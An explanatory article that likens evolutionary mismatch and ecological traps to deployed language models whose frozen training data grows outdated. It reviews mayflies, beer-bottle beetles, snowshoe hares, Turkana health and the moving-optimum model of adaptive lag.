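# Evolutionary lag and outdated assumptions in deployed AI models

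## Mismatch in organisms and in trained models

Evolutionary mismatch is the harm that results when a trait that evolved in one environment works badly in another. Biologists use the idea to explain some human diseases and the decline of some wild species in places that people have altered. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a similar problem. A developer trains a model on text written up to a certain date and releases it some months later. People then use it for a year or two, sometimes longer, while the world keeps changing. An expectation that the training text once justified can become false in that time, but the model keeps it.

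How far the comparison reaches depends on details on both sides: what selection or training preserves, and what can still change afterwards.

### A trait and two environments

In *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024) define evolutionary mismatch using three parts: a trait (T), the ancestral environment where it evolved (E1), and the new environment where the organism now lives (E2). A mismatch exists when T does harm in E2 that it did not do in E1. Harm usually means lower fitness, or fewer offspring, but they also count damage to health and welfare, so a disease of old age that barely affects reproduction can qualify. They exclude traits that are neutral or useful in the new environment.

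The human taste for sugar and fat (T) is a familiar case of mismatch. It evolved where rich food was scarce (E1), and it led people to eat such food whenever they found it. Where sweets and fried food are cheap and plentiful (E2), the same taste damages health, even though the taste itself is not defective. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* draws the general lesson that the trouble comes from an old trait in a new setting, and that a researcher who looks only for a defect in the trait will miss the cause.

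Lloyd and colleagues define the concept broadly enough to include traits that were never useful. Birds on remote islands often have no fear of mammals. Their fearlessness may have freed them for other activities, or it may simply have built up through mutations that selection had no reason to remove, and either way it becomes a disaster once rats or cats arrive. The classic case is narrower: T was useful in E1 and does worse in E2. The comparison with language models rests on this classic case, because training rewards expectations that were right about the training text. (An evolutionary trap is narrower again: a once reliable cue now leads an organism to a harmful choice although a better one is available.)

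Mismatch arises because natural selection adapts populations to past conditions, which may no longer hold. In *Understanding Natural Selection*, Gregory (2009) describes selection as a two-step process. First, mutation and the reshuffling of genes produce new variants, regardless of whether they will help. Then individuals whose variants suit current conditions leave more offspring than the rest. Suppose that dark colouring protects an animal in a certain place. Pale animals don't turn dark, but dark animals leave more young, so the share of dark animals grows over many generations until almost all are dark. Future usefulness cannot make a trait spread, so, as Gregory points out, adaptations always fit the conditions that past generations met. If the place changes and pale colouring becomes safer, almost all of the population will still be dark when the change comes.

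How long a mismatch lasts depends on the strength of selection, how heritable the trait is and whether better variants exist. Some mismatches never go away. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* gives the example of RuBisCO, the enzyme that plants and many microbes use to take carbon from the air. It evolved when the atmosphere held almost no oxygen, and oxygen interferes with it. Living things still depend on the enzyme billions of years later, but they have evolved other traits that keep oxygen away from it or repair the damage.

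### How a language model is made

A language model is mainly a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a passage of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training sets the weights in stages. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, a September 2026 model, on large and diverse datasets and then gave it substantial post-training, which turns the model into an assistant that behaves as the company wants.

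In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text by assigning probabilities to the possible tokens. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If nine in ten of the relevant passages name the same person as head of a company, a perfectly pretrained model gives that name a probability of about 0.9. Text that has not been written yet cannot affect the average, so pretraining is backward-looking in the same sense as selection is in Gregory's account.

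Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on more than ten trillion tokens of text, including software code and synthetic (model-written) text, according to its *Training Data Summary* (2026). Training data also has a cutoff date, which for the public internet material used to train Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was March 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. The same report lists the other sources of training data for those two models as contractors, other companies, consenting users and Anthropic's own systems.

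Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer continues training the model on example conversations, often written by an earlier or different model. Reinforcement learning follows. The model produces many answers to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human preferences, another model or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Both stages use material created at different times, so a conversation written two years before release can bring that year's assumptions into a new model.

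A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data. Its knowledge of a given subject often stops earlier, at what can be called an effective cutoff. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* lists July 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data and January 2025 as the date through which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable.

When training ends, the developer freezes the weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that a name without a date, such as "claude-sonnet-4-6", stands for one fixed set of weights, and that any updated version gets a new name. Customers often assume that such a name points to the newest version. The software around the model, such as the filters that screen requests for safety, can change and slightly alter the model's behaviour, but it adds nothing to what the weights contain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* offers developers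 the same kind of fixed snapshot, so that a product built on the model keeps behaving as it did when they tested it. The model's knowledge cutoff is 30 April 2026, so developers who keep the snapshot for stability also keep its old knowledge.

The gap then widens the longer a model stays in use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a training cutoff of June 2026, a release on 1 September 2026 and a retirement no sooner than 1 September 2027. The model was therefore two months out of date at release and will be at least fourteen months out of date when it is retired. Older models fell further behind. Claude Opus 3 had training data up to August 2023, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and the company's *Model deprecations* dates its retirement from the API to 5 January 2026, about twenty-eight months later.

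Developers have two common ways to give a frozen model newer information. A system prompt is text that the developer or operator places before the user's first message, and it can contain today's date or an account of recent events. Web search lets the model send queries and read the results before it answers, if the service offers it and, as Anthropic's *Models overview* notes, an organisation's administrator has not switched it off. Neither method changes the weights. Both resemble the traits that evolved around RuBisCO, which limit the damage from an old component without replacing it.

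### One model and a series of models

Gregory writes, "Organisms do not evolve; populations evolve." A similar confusion arises when people speak of "Claude" or "ChatGPT" as one thing that its maker keeps up to date. On its help page, Anthropic says it is constantly updating Claude's data, then gives a fixed cutoff for each model. Both statements are true because Anthropic updates the data by releasing new models, and each model's cutoff stays the same.

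A single deployed model can only be mismatched, because the gap between its cutoff and the current date grows every day until the model is retired. Individual organisms can be mismatched too. Towards the end of the Second World War, the German occupiers imposed a seven-month famine on the Dutch. Decades later, people who had been in the womb at the time had more diet-related disease than people born earlier or later. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* favours the explanation that the body sets its metabolism before birth according to the food then available, because in the human past early scarcity reliably meant scarcity for life. When the famine ended and food became plentiful, these people still had a metabolism prepared for hunger. Similarly, a trained model's settings fit the information available early on, but the model then works for a long time under other conditions.

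A series of model releases changes over time, so it can lag as a population does. Lag is the distance between the present optimum and the current position of the population or series. Anthropic's range of models in the autumn of 2026 shows the difference between a single model and a series. The table gives the knowledge cutoffs Anthropic listed when it released Fable 5.1 in September, and those of the range that had replaced it by November.

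| Line | Model in early September 2026 | Cutoff | Model in November 2026 | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable | Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | Fable 5.2 | June 2026 |
| Opus | Opus 5 | May 2026 | Opus 5.5 | June 2026 |
| Sonnet | Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 |
| Haiku | Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 |

In early September, a customer could choose among four models whose reliable knowledge ended as much as sixteen months apart. The next release in the small, cheap Haiku line closed that entire gap, but Haiku 4.5's cutoff did not change, so any product still running on it was as far behind as before. A new release can also be more capable than the last one without being more up to date. Fable 5.2 came out in November with the same June cutoff as Fable 5.1, so it was more than four months behind on the day of its release, compared with two months for Fable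 5.1.

A population changes because some of its members leave more offspring than others, whereas a series of models changes because a company gathers newer text and trains again. The company can choose when to do so and what to include.

### Missing facts and stale priors

A stale prior is an expectation that a model learned from its training data and that has since become outdated. Stale priors can concern the date, facts or norms. For example, a model may treat the year its training text ended as the current year, name an official who has since left office, or follow a standard of good practice or acceptable wording that professionals in the field no longer use.

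A stale prior differs from a missing fact in that the model already has an answer, which was once correct. Facts about events after a model's cutoff are missing unless somebody supplies them. This need not do much harm, since a model that detects the gap can report it or look the answer up, though a model that fails to detect it may guess. A missing fact tends to spread the model's expectations over many possible answers, and this uncertainty can prompt a search. A stale prior concentrates expectations on an old answer, so the model has no reason to search.

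One change to Anthropic's programming interface could produce both faults. For years, programs that called a language model commonly set its "temperature", a number that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. Anthropic removed that setting in the version of the interface dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes it now returns an error. A model with a training cutoff of June 2026 would not know about the change. If a programmer asks it what changed in the October version, the date in the question shows that the model is missing a fact and should consult the documentation. If a programmer asks it to write code that calls Claude, nothing in the request points to a gap, so the model may follow the familiar pattern and include the temperature setting, which would make the program fail.

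Developers already write instructions that address both faults. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5 about a suspension, connected with export controls, that happened after the model's training cutoff. The passage supplies the missing fact by describing the events, and it states that the model knows of them only from this notice. It also tells the model to confirm the events if a user asks and not to deny them, an instruction that would be unnecessary if ignorance were the only risk. Because the notice will also go out of date, the prompt tells the model to check for newer information whenever it can search.

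## How an adaptation comes to misfire

An adaptation misfires in four steps. First, a feature of the environment (a cue) reliably accompanies a benefit. Animals that respond to the cue leave more offspring, so selection spreads the response. Then the environment changes, and the cue no longer leads to the benefit. Animals still respond to the cue because they inherited the response from ancestors for which it worked.

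Mayflies lay their eggs in water, which they find by horizontally polarised light, in which the waves vibrate mainly from side to side. Water is the main natural source of such light, so flying towards it used to lead mayflies to a pond or stream. Some asphalt roads now polarise sunlight in the same way. *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) describes field experiments showing that a road can attract mayflies much more strongly than water does. The insects lay their eggs on the road, and all the eggs die.

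A mayfly has to decide where to lay its eggs before it can see whether they hatch. Animals face the same difficulty in most of their choices, so they rely on cues that, as Robertson and Hutto explain, are usually at least one step removed from whatever makes a choice good. Selection preserves the mayfly's attraction to polarised light, which is useful only while polarised light indicates water.

Learning sometimes corrects the error, but only after an animal has made its first response to something new. According to *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (Greggor and colleagues, 2019), that first response is often one that used to be adaptive, such as attacking what smells like food or fleeing what smells like danger. A mayfly can't learn from the error because it never finds out what happened to its eggs.

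Selection can also remove the error over generations. *Trojan Females and Judas Goats* (Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing, 2017) cites the red-legged frog, which took 70 years to evolve avoidance of the bullfrog, an introduced competitor. The butterfly *Pieris oleracea* adapted differently. It had come to prefer garlic mustard, an invasive plant on which its caterpillars did badly. Where the plant became more abundant than the native hosts, the caterpillars came to do better on it, so the old preference did less harm.

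### Traps and traits that have lost their use

A trait that has merely lost its use does no harm, so it is not a mismatch. If every predator disappeared from a forest where hares turn white in winter, the hares' white coats would no longer protect them but would not endanger them either.

In a trap, an organism makes a choice that harms it. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, trace these traps to sudden human changes to an environment. Biologists call the trap ecological when the choice is where to live. The broader term, evolutionary trap, also covers choices of food, mates, routes and timing.

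Robertson and Hutto divide traps by how strongly the animal prefers the bad option. In an equal-preference trap, the animal chooses the bad option as readily as the good one. Chestnut-collared longspurs, which are small songbirds, settle as readily in stands of a non-native plant as in native vegetation, although predators take more of their nests there and the chicks grow more slowly. In a severe trap, the animal prefers the worse option. Dragonflies fly to pools of crude oil even when suitable water is nearby, stick to the surface and die. A severe trap threatens a population more because it draws animals away from good habitat.

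Proving that a trap exists is difficult. Robertson and Hutto require evidence that animals prefer the poor option, or at least do not avoid it, and that those choosing it survive or reproduce less well than those choosing something else. They found that only five of 45 papers that reported traps, or that other researchers had cited as doing so, met this standard. The most common problem was how researchers measured preference. Many had counted the animals in each habitat, but a poor habitat can be crowded because dominant individuals have driven the others out of a good one. The evidence has since grown. Robertson and colleagues searched 594 papers in 2017 and found 44 with data that clearly demonstrated a trap.

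### Beetles and beer bottles

In September 1981, at Dongara in Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw a male jewel beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, trying to mate with a discarded beer bottle. The females are large, golden brown and flightless. The males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for them, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*.

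The two men found three more bottles, two of them with males attached, and then set four bottles side by side on open ground as a small test. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), two of the bottles had attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles in all. One held on while ants bit its genitals, and none left until the researchers removed it.

Gwynne and Rentz (1983) suggest in *Beetles on the Bottle* that the males responded to the colour of the glass and to light reflected from its small raised bumps. A female's wing cases have a similar colour and shine. Robertson and colleagues put more weight on size, since a bottle is far larger than any female. They also report that green bottles do not attract males, so size and texture are not enough without the right colour. Biologists call an exaggerated version of a natural cue a supernormal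 stimulus, and it often produces an abnormally strong response. In the beetle's past, a male that preferred size and shine would not have been drawn away from females by something larger and shinier, so selection did not set an upper limit on the preference.

Gwynne also said in an interview for Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* that selection has not made males very careful, because sperm takes few resources to produce and a male that occasionally mates with the wrong object loses little. Bottles made this mistake more dangerous. Rentz recalled that predatory ants were dragging beetles off the bottles, and that beetle remains littered the ground around the more attractive bottles.

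The beetles are the most famous example of a trap, but the evidence is slight. The test used six males and four bottles, and showed that males accept bottles and stay on them. It included no live female for comparison, so it could not show whether a male would choose a bottle over a female, and it did not measure how many young the local population lost.

### Turtles and artificial light

Sea turtle hatchlings leave the nest at night and find the sea by heading toward light from the open horizon, which on an undeveloped beach lies over the water. Robertson and Hutto use them to illustrate how a cue can stop reliably indicating what it once did. Lights on beachfront buildings lead hatchlings inland, where they are unlikely to survive. The hatchlings still respond to light as they did before, and the sea is still the right destination, but people have added a second source of light away from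 the water.

A hatchling makes this journey once and has little chance to learn from a mistake, so the remedy has to come from its surroundings. *Freeing Animals From Our Evolutionary Traps* (Zimmer, 2013) suggests removing the lights or restoring the sand dunes to block them. Either change makes the old response useful again without any evolution. Similarly, a thin white border around a solar panel makes it unattractive to aquatic insects that mistake panels for water.

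### What makes a trap severe

Robertson and Hutto distinguish three ways a trap can form, according to what has changed. A poor option may become more attractive, as when a road polarises light more strongly than a pond. A good option may lose its value but keep its appearance, as when foresters spray a wood and kill the insects that a bird expects to find among fresh green leaves. Both changes may also happen together. Indigo buntings like to nest at forest edges, and the sharp edges that people create by felling trees attract both the birds and the predators that eat their young.

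In 2013, Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih reviewed 445 studies of traps. By Zimmer's account, 86 per cent of the severe traps combined danger with heightened attraction. According to the three biologists, an animal is most likely to fall into a trap when the new thing closely resembles an old cue, when that cue used to be reliable, and when ignoring it would once have been disastrous. If they are right, the responses most likely to trap an animal are those that used to serve it best.

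Robertson and colleagues later combined 32 sets of results from 27 papers to measure the damage. They expressed the loss of survival or reproduction as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in units of standard deviation. The average was 1.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.0 to 1.7), which is a large effect. Severe traps had a higher average than equal-preference traps. Robertson and colleagues take this as confirmation that stronger preferences for bad options do more harm, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so the conclusion is less secure than it sounds. How a trap formed made a clearer difference. Traps in which a poor option had become more attractive did significantly more harm than the others.

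A population's risk of extinction depends on more than the harm a trap does to individual animals. *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (Fletcher and colleagues, 2012) presents a mathematical model in which traps were more likely to wipe out a population when existing habitat had deteriorated than when people had added new trap habitat. Rapid evolution also had considerable potential to rescue the population in the model. As Schlaepfer and colleagues had argued, a population goes extinct if its numbers fall below a critical size before it adapts.

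### The snowshoe hare

Snowshoe hares are brown in summer and white in winter, which hides them from lynx, owls and other predators. The time of year is the cue for the change. In the Montana populations that biologists have followed, the autumn moult starts at a fixed time and proceeds at a fixed rate, whether or not snow has fallen. As the climate warms, snow arrives later and melts earlier, so a white hare may sit on brown ground. This is a mismatch rather than a trap, because the hare has not chosen a worse option over a better one.

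Zimova, Mills and Nowak (2016), in *High fitness costs of climate change-induced camouflage mismatch*, measured the harm that camouflage mismatch does to hares. They fitted 186 hares at two sites in western Montana with radio collars between 2009 and 2012 and tried to find each animal every week. They estimated the percentage of its coat that was white and the percentage of the nearby ground that had snow on it, and took the difference as the contrast. A fully white hare on bare ground has a contrast of 100 per cent, and they counted a hare as mismatched at 60 per cent or more. Predators killed 124 of the 186 hares during the study.

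| Contrast between coat and ground | Chance of surviving the week |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 |
| 60% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 0.89 |

A drop of a few percentage points in weekly survival compounds over a year. The chance of surviving the year is *s*₀ to the power of (52 − *m*), multiplied by *s*₆₀ to the power of *m*, where *s*₀ is weekly survival for a hidden hare, *s*₆₀ is weekly survival at 60 per cent contrast and *m* is the number of mismatched weeks. At the time of the study, the average hare spent less than one week a year mismatched. Climate projections for the area add 8.4 weeks by the end of the century if emissions stay high. Zimova and colleagues calculate that annual survival would then fall from 0.093 to 0.070, and a nearby population that had been growing by 15 per cent a year would shrink by 12 per cent a year instead. With medium-low emissions, that population would barely hold steady.

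These projections assume that the hares do not evolve. They might, because individuals differ greatly in when they moult. On some days the researchers saw hares that had barely begun to change colour and others that had almost finished. If these differences are heritable, selection could favour hares that moult later in autumn. Limited studies of captive animals suggest that they are, but nobody had measured heritability in the wild. Some coastal populations of colour-changing species have already lost the white coat where snow is brief or erratic.

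The harm from a mismatched coat also varies from place to place, and mismatch can even improve survival. In *Coat color mismatch improves survival of a keystone boreal herbivore*, Kennah, Peers and colleagues found that Yukon hares that had turned white before the snow came had an 86.5 per cent lower risk of death in autumn. The researchers suggest that the winter coat insulates better and that the hares' metabolism slows when they grow it. When the temperature was between 0 and −10 °C, white hares fed for 17 to 77 minutes less per day than brown ones. *Does coat colour influence survival?* (2023) drew on field data from 1977 to 2020. According to Cabin Radio's *Snowshoe hares are mistiming their colour change as the climate warms*, it found that hares with whiter coats in autumn were more likely to survive the winter, and that coat colour in spring had no noticeable effect on survival in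 summer.

The Montana result was also statistically fragile. The estimated effect of contrast on survival was strongly negative, but its 95 per cent interval ran almost to zero. The safest reading is that a white coat on brown ground makes hares easier to see but keeps them warmer, and that the balance depends on the local climate and predators. Establishing a mismatch therefore requires measuring the harm as well as observing that a trait doesn't match its surroundings.

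### Testing a human disease

Human biologists face the same problem with heart disease, diabetes and obesity. *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* (Lea, Clark and colleagues, 2023) examines when the concept of mismatch fits. Four tests follow from its definition.

1. The disease is more common or more severe in the new environment than in the old one, among people of similar ancestry and age.
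2. An identifiable difference between the two environments causes the increase. Longer lives or better diagnosis can also make a disease look more common.
3. A known process in the body connects that difference to the illness.
4. For the classic form of mismatch, the trait was useful in the old environment. This calls for evidence of past selection, for instance genetic variants that spread because they helped and that now raise the risk of disease.

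The first test is difficult in rich countries, where almost nobody still lives in conditions like the old ones. The Turkana of north-west Kenya offer a rare comparison. They are historically nomadic herders whose traditional diet is about 80 per cent milk, meat and blood. In recent decades towns have grown up in and near their lands, and many Turkana have moved to large cities in central Kenya. People of the same ancestry now live in very different conditions, and the change has been too fast for new genetic adaptation to explain differences between them.

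*Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health* (2026) reports that Turkana who live in cities have more body fat, higher cholesterol and higher blood pressure than those who live remotely or produce their own food. This fits the first test, though people who move to cities may already have differed from those who stayed.

The second test is to identify what about the city causes the harm, which has no simple answer because too many things change at once. *The Evolutionary Misfit* (2025), a review of mismatch and chronic disease, lists processed food, physical inactivity, reduced contact with microbes and artificial light at night. The 2026 study tried to separate the components of lifestyle change in the Turkana and one other Indigenous group, and identified the built environment as a key driver.

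*The effects of lifestyle change on indicators of cardiometabolic health* (2023) found a similar gradient among another herding people, the Daasanach, without a move to a city. The study examined 225 adults in 2019 and 2020. Those who lived closer to a market had higher blood pressure and were more likely to have hypertension. Body fat rose with socioeconomic status. The study examined each person only once, so it shows an association with market life but can't establish what would happen to a given person who moved.

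Even large comparisons of health cannot meet the fourth test, because they do not show what selection favoured. The Turkana Health and Genomics Project collects genetic data from the same communities as its interviews, body measurements and blood markers. *Development and Assessment of Tailored Illustrations* (2026) describes this combination, which lets researchers ask whether variants that spread among herders have different effects in town.

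### Have people really been left behind?

The strongest dissent concerns the adaptive-lag hypothesis, which holds that technology has changed human surroundings so fast that people in general now live with an unusually large gap between the conditions they evolved for and the conditions they meet. Some evolutionary psychologists had spoken of people walking modern streets with stone-age brains. *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis* (Laland and Brown, 2006) named the hypothesis and argued against it. Laland and Brown accept that every species lags to some extent, since no population can respond to new conditions instantly, but they deny that the human lag is exceptionally large.

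Their case begins with niche construction, in which organisms change their surroundings and so change the selection that acts on them. Earthworms descend from aquatic animals and still have bodies suited to water. They survive on land because their burrowing changes the soil so that they can draw water from it. People do something similar with clothes, fires, houses and air conditioning. A city looks very different from the African savanna, but people built it to suit human bodies, and a person indoors may experience much the same temperatures as an ancestor did in a mild season.

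When people create a problem, they can often solve it with another invention long before their genes could adapt. Crowded towns brought measles, smallpox and typhoid, and for a time their inhabitants were badly mismatched to their environment. Sewers, clean water and vaccines later reduced the danger. Some children who would have seen well in an earlier environment became short-sighted from close work such as reading, but glasses removed most of the disadvantage.

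Where invention fails, selection acts on genes, and it can act faster than biologists once believed. Laland and Brown cite a review of 63 field studies. At the median strength of selection in those studies, a trait would shift by one standard deviation in about 25 generations, or roughly 500 years for humans, if selection kept acting in the same direction. The genes that let adults digest milk became common among herding peoples after dairy farming spread. In West Africa, some Kwa-speaking farmers cleared forest to grow yams. Mosquitoes bred in the standing water that collected in the clearings, and malaria increased. The sickle-cell variant, which protects people who carry one copy, became more common among these farmers but not among Kwa speakers who farmed differently.

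Laland and Brown's main evidence that the three processes work is the growth of the human population. They argue that if modern behaviour were largely maladaptive, the population should have shrunk. Instead, it grew fastest after people took up farming, and later medicine and industry, which are the things that separate modern life from the Stone Age.

This is good evidence about reproduction and counts heavily against the broad form of the hypothesis, but it is much weaker evidence about health. A population can grow while many of its older members develop diabetes or heart disease, because most have had their children by then. It can also grow while one trait does harm, if other changes, such as a secure food supply, do more good.

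Niche construction can also create a mismatch. People alter their surroundings for profit, convenience and pleasure as well as to suit their bodies, and the results accumulate. A 2023 review, *The future of evolutionary medicine*, argues that human changes to the environment can exceed what the body can adapt to, whatever need prompted them. Its clearest example is obesity, with the diabetes and cardiovascular disease that accompany it. These rose rapidly in rich countries after the Second World War, as companies developed and marketed processed food. Eighty years is about four human generations, far fewer than the 25 in Laland and Brown's estimate. The move from herding to city life among the Turkana took even less time.

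The two sides hardly disagree about diet. Laland and Brown themselves name the taste for salt, fat and sugar as a case of adaptive lag, though they regard it as an exception, and it may last until some new technology or genetic change deals with it. Claims of this kind hold up best because they concern a particular trait and a particular environmental change, and because researchers can compare people who have undergone the change with people who have not. The evidence on blood pressure, cholesterol and body fat in herding peoples also supports a claim of this kind, although the genetic part needs separate proof.

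Claims that the mind lags behind its environment have weaker support. Evolutionary psychologists have argued that mental mechanisms cannot change quickly because they depend on many genes working together. Laland and Brown reply that the genetic basis of nearly all the proposed mechanisms is unknown, and that some traits that depend on many genes respond quickly to selection. The idea of a stone-age brain remains a conjecture until someone identifies the mechanism and measures the harm it does in one environment and not in the other.

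## How far a population trails a moving optimum

How far a population lags behind its environment depends on how fast conditions change and how fast it responds. Biologists relate the two with the moving-optimum model, which Michael Lynch and Russell Lande developed in the early 1990s and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended in 1995. The model covers traits that vary continuously and depend on many genes, such as body size or the date a bird lays its first egg. At any time, one value of the trait is best for survival, and this optimum moves as the environment changes.

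### Where the gap settles

Suppose that the optimum moves by a distance *k* every generation, always in the same direction. Selection pulls the population's average after it. Bürger and Krall (2004), in *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments*, show that the average closes a fraction *s* of the gap each generation:

*s* = *G* / (*G* + *V*)

*G* is the genetic variance, the part of the variation among individuals that comes from inherited differences. *V* is the width of the fitness function, the curve that relates the trait to survival. When *V* is large, survival falls slowly with distance from the optimum, so selection is weak and *s* is small.

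When the optimum starts to move, the gap is small, and a fraction *s* of it is less than *k*. The gap therefore grows. As it grows, the population makes up more ground each generation, until it gains exactly the distance *k* that the optimum moves. From then on *s* × lag = *k*, which gives:

lag = *k* / *s*

The same result holds for anything that closes a fixed fraction of a gap at each step, including a learning system.

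With a genetic variance of 0.5, a width of 20 and an optimum that moves by 0.05 per generation, *s* is 0.5/20.5, or about 0.024, and the lag is about 2.05. In these units the variation that is not inherited has a variance of 1, so the trait's total variance is 1.5 and the lag is about 1.7 standard deviations. Dividing the lag by *k* gives a delay of 1/*s* generations, which does not depend on how fast the optimum moves. In this example, the average individual suits the conditions of 41 generations ago.

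The lag load is the fitness a population loses because its average is away from the optimum. The fitness function is a bell curve, so the logarithm of fitness falls with the square of the distance. The loss is lag² / 2(*G* + *V*), or about 0.10 in the example, which is roughly a tenth of average survival. The table shows the effect of doubling one quantity while the others stay the same.

| Case | *s* | Lag | Loss of log fitness |
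|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.024 | 2.05 | 0.10 |
| Optimum moves twice as fast | 0.024 | 4.10 | 0.41 |
| Fitness function twice as wide | 0.012 | 4.05 | 0.20 |
| Twice the genetic variance | 0.048 | 1.05 | 0.03 |

Doubling the optimum's speed doubles the lag and quadruples the loss. In the third row, a wider fitness function makes each unit of distance less harmful, yet the population loses more. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) explain in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* that under weak selection, a population falls further behind the optimum before selection becomes strong enough for it to keep up. Very strong selection also causes losses, because it kills many individuals that differ only slightly from the optimum, even when the population's average is exactly at the optimum.

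Papers define the width differently, so their numbers are not interchangeable. Bürger and Krall give an individual at distance *d* from the optimum a survival chance of exp(−*d*²/2ω²). The *V* in the formula for *s* is ω² plus the variance that is not inherited, because random differences between individuals weaken the link between genes and survival. When that variance is 1, a *V* of 20 means an ω² of 19. Kopp and Matuszewski write *V*ₛ for this effective width. Kopp, Nassar and Pardoux, in *Phenotypic lag and population extinction in the moving-optimum model*, omit the 2 from the exponent, so their measure of width is twice ω² for the same curve.

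### Sudden and steady change

If the optimum instead shifts once, suddenly, and then stays where it is, the population still closes a fraction *s* of the gap each generation, so the gap shrinks towards zero. The next table shows the example population after a sudden shift of 2.05, and during steady movement of 0.05 per generation, starting from a perfect fit.

| Generations | Gap after a sudden shift | Gap under steady change |
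|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.05 | 0 |
| 28 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.88 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 2.04 |

After a sudden shift, the population is worst off at the start, and its numbers may fall for many generations before it has adapted enough to recover. According to Kopp and Matuszewski, it survives this period only if the shift was not too large and the population was big enough to begin with. Under steady change there is no later recovery, so the population has to replace its losses in every generation.

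### The critical rate

Whether it can do so depends on how many offspring it produces. If each individual has *b* offspring before selection acts, the population holds its numbers as long as *b* times average survival is at least 1. The critical rate is the speed of the optimum at which this product is exactly 1 once the lag has settled. Bürger and Krall give an approximation:

critical rate ≈ *G* × √(2 ln *b* / *V*)

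With two offspring per individual, the example population has a critical rate of about 0.13 per generation, or 11 per cent of a standard deviation. At the original rate of 0.05, it survives but permanently lags behind the optimum.

Above the critical rate the population dies out, but the decline can start late. If the optimum moved by 0.2 per generation, the example population would still produce enough surviving young to fill its habitat for a little over 40 generations. A biologist who watched the trait change steadily during that time could easily conclude that the species was coping. After that, deaths would exceed births. A shrinking population loses genetic variance by chance, which lowers *s*, widens the gap and speeds up the decline.

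Generation time matters too, because the climate changes more per generation when generations are longer. Murray, Wright and Araya-Ajoy (2023), in *Evolutionary rescue from climate change*, collected estimates for three birds. If selection on laying date were equally strong in all three, and a degree of warming moved the optimum equally far, their formula would give the great tit a critical rate nearly four times that of the common gull. The gull starts breeding later and multiplies more slowly. The song sparrow's critical rate would be about thirteen times the gull's, though that figure uses a growth rate from the rock sparrow.

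The simple formula leaves out several factors, most of which make survival harder. Bürger and Krall report that mild random fluctuations around the trend can cut the expected time to extinction by a factor of ten or more. Kopp, Nassar and Pardoux show that chance fluctuations in the lag eventually cause extinction even when the average lag is tolerable. In *Avoiding extinction under nonlinear environmental change*, Greenspoon and Spencer (2021) found that change that speeds up or slows down is more dangerous than steady change at the same average rate, unless plasticity is strong or genetic variation is plentiful.

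The formula also requires the pull towards the optimum to keep increasing with distance. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, point out that this can fail for fitness functions of other shapes. Beyond a certain distance, the pull is then too weak for the population to keep up, and the gap grows without limit.

One omitted factor that helps the population is that steady change makes rare gene variants more common and so increases the genetic variance, up to fourfold in simulations of large populations. Populations with an effective size below 200 or 300 gain almost nothing from this, and the increase may come too late if the environment is changing fast.

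### Simulating 119,984 populations

Biologists have long used a tenth of a standard deviation per generation as a rough upper limit on the rate of sustained evolution. Faster change does happen, but with high mortality. Kopp and Matuszewski cite a drought in which the beaks of Darwin's finches changed by 0.66 standard deviations while 85 per cent of the birds died.

Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, looked for a firmer figure. They simulated 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, each with one trait that depended on between 100 and 5,000 genes. They drew the trait's variance, its heritability and the supply of new mutations from distributions fitted to published measurements of plants and animals. The strength of selection and the speed of the optimum also varied between populations.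 The optimum stayed fixed for the first 10,000 generations, during which 16 populations died out, and then moved steadily for up to 240,000 generations.

Of the remaining 119,984 populations, 6,158 (5.1 per cent) survived to the end. The median time to extinction across all of them was 141 generations. The survival rate depends on the speeds the researchers chose, many of which were far higher than the surviving populations could have kept up with, so it is not a forecast for wild species. The speeds that survivors sustained are more informative, with a median of about 3 per cent of a standard deviation per generation and the middle half between roughly 1 and 7 per cent.

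Mutation gave the survivors about twice as much new variation as the others. After adjusting for this, Pagel and colleagues put the median sustainable rate at 1.9 per cent. A version of the critical-rate formula, applied to the same survivors, gave 2.2 per cent. They conclude that most species can sustain no more than about 2 to 4 per cent, so a trait needs 25 to 50 generations to shift by one standard deviation. Laland and Brown's estimate of 25 generations is at the fast end of that range.

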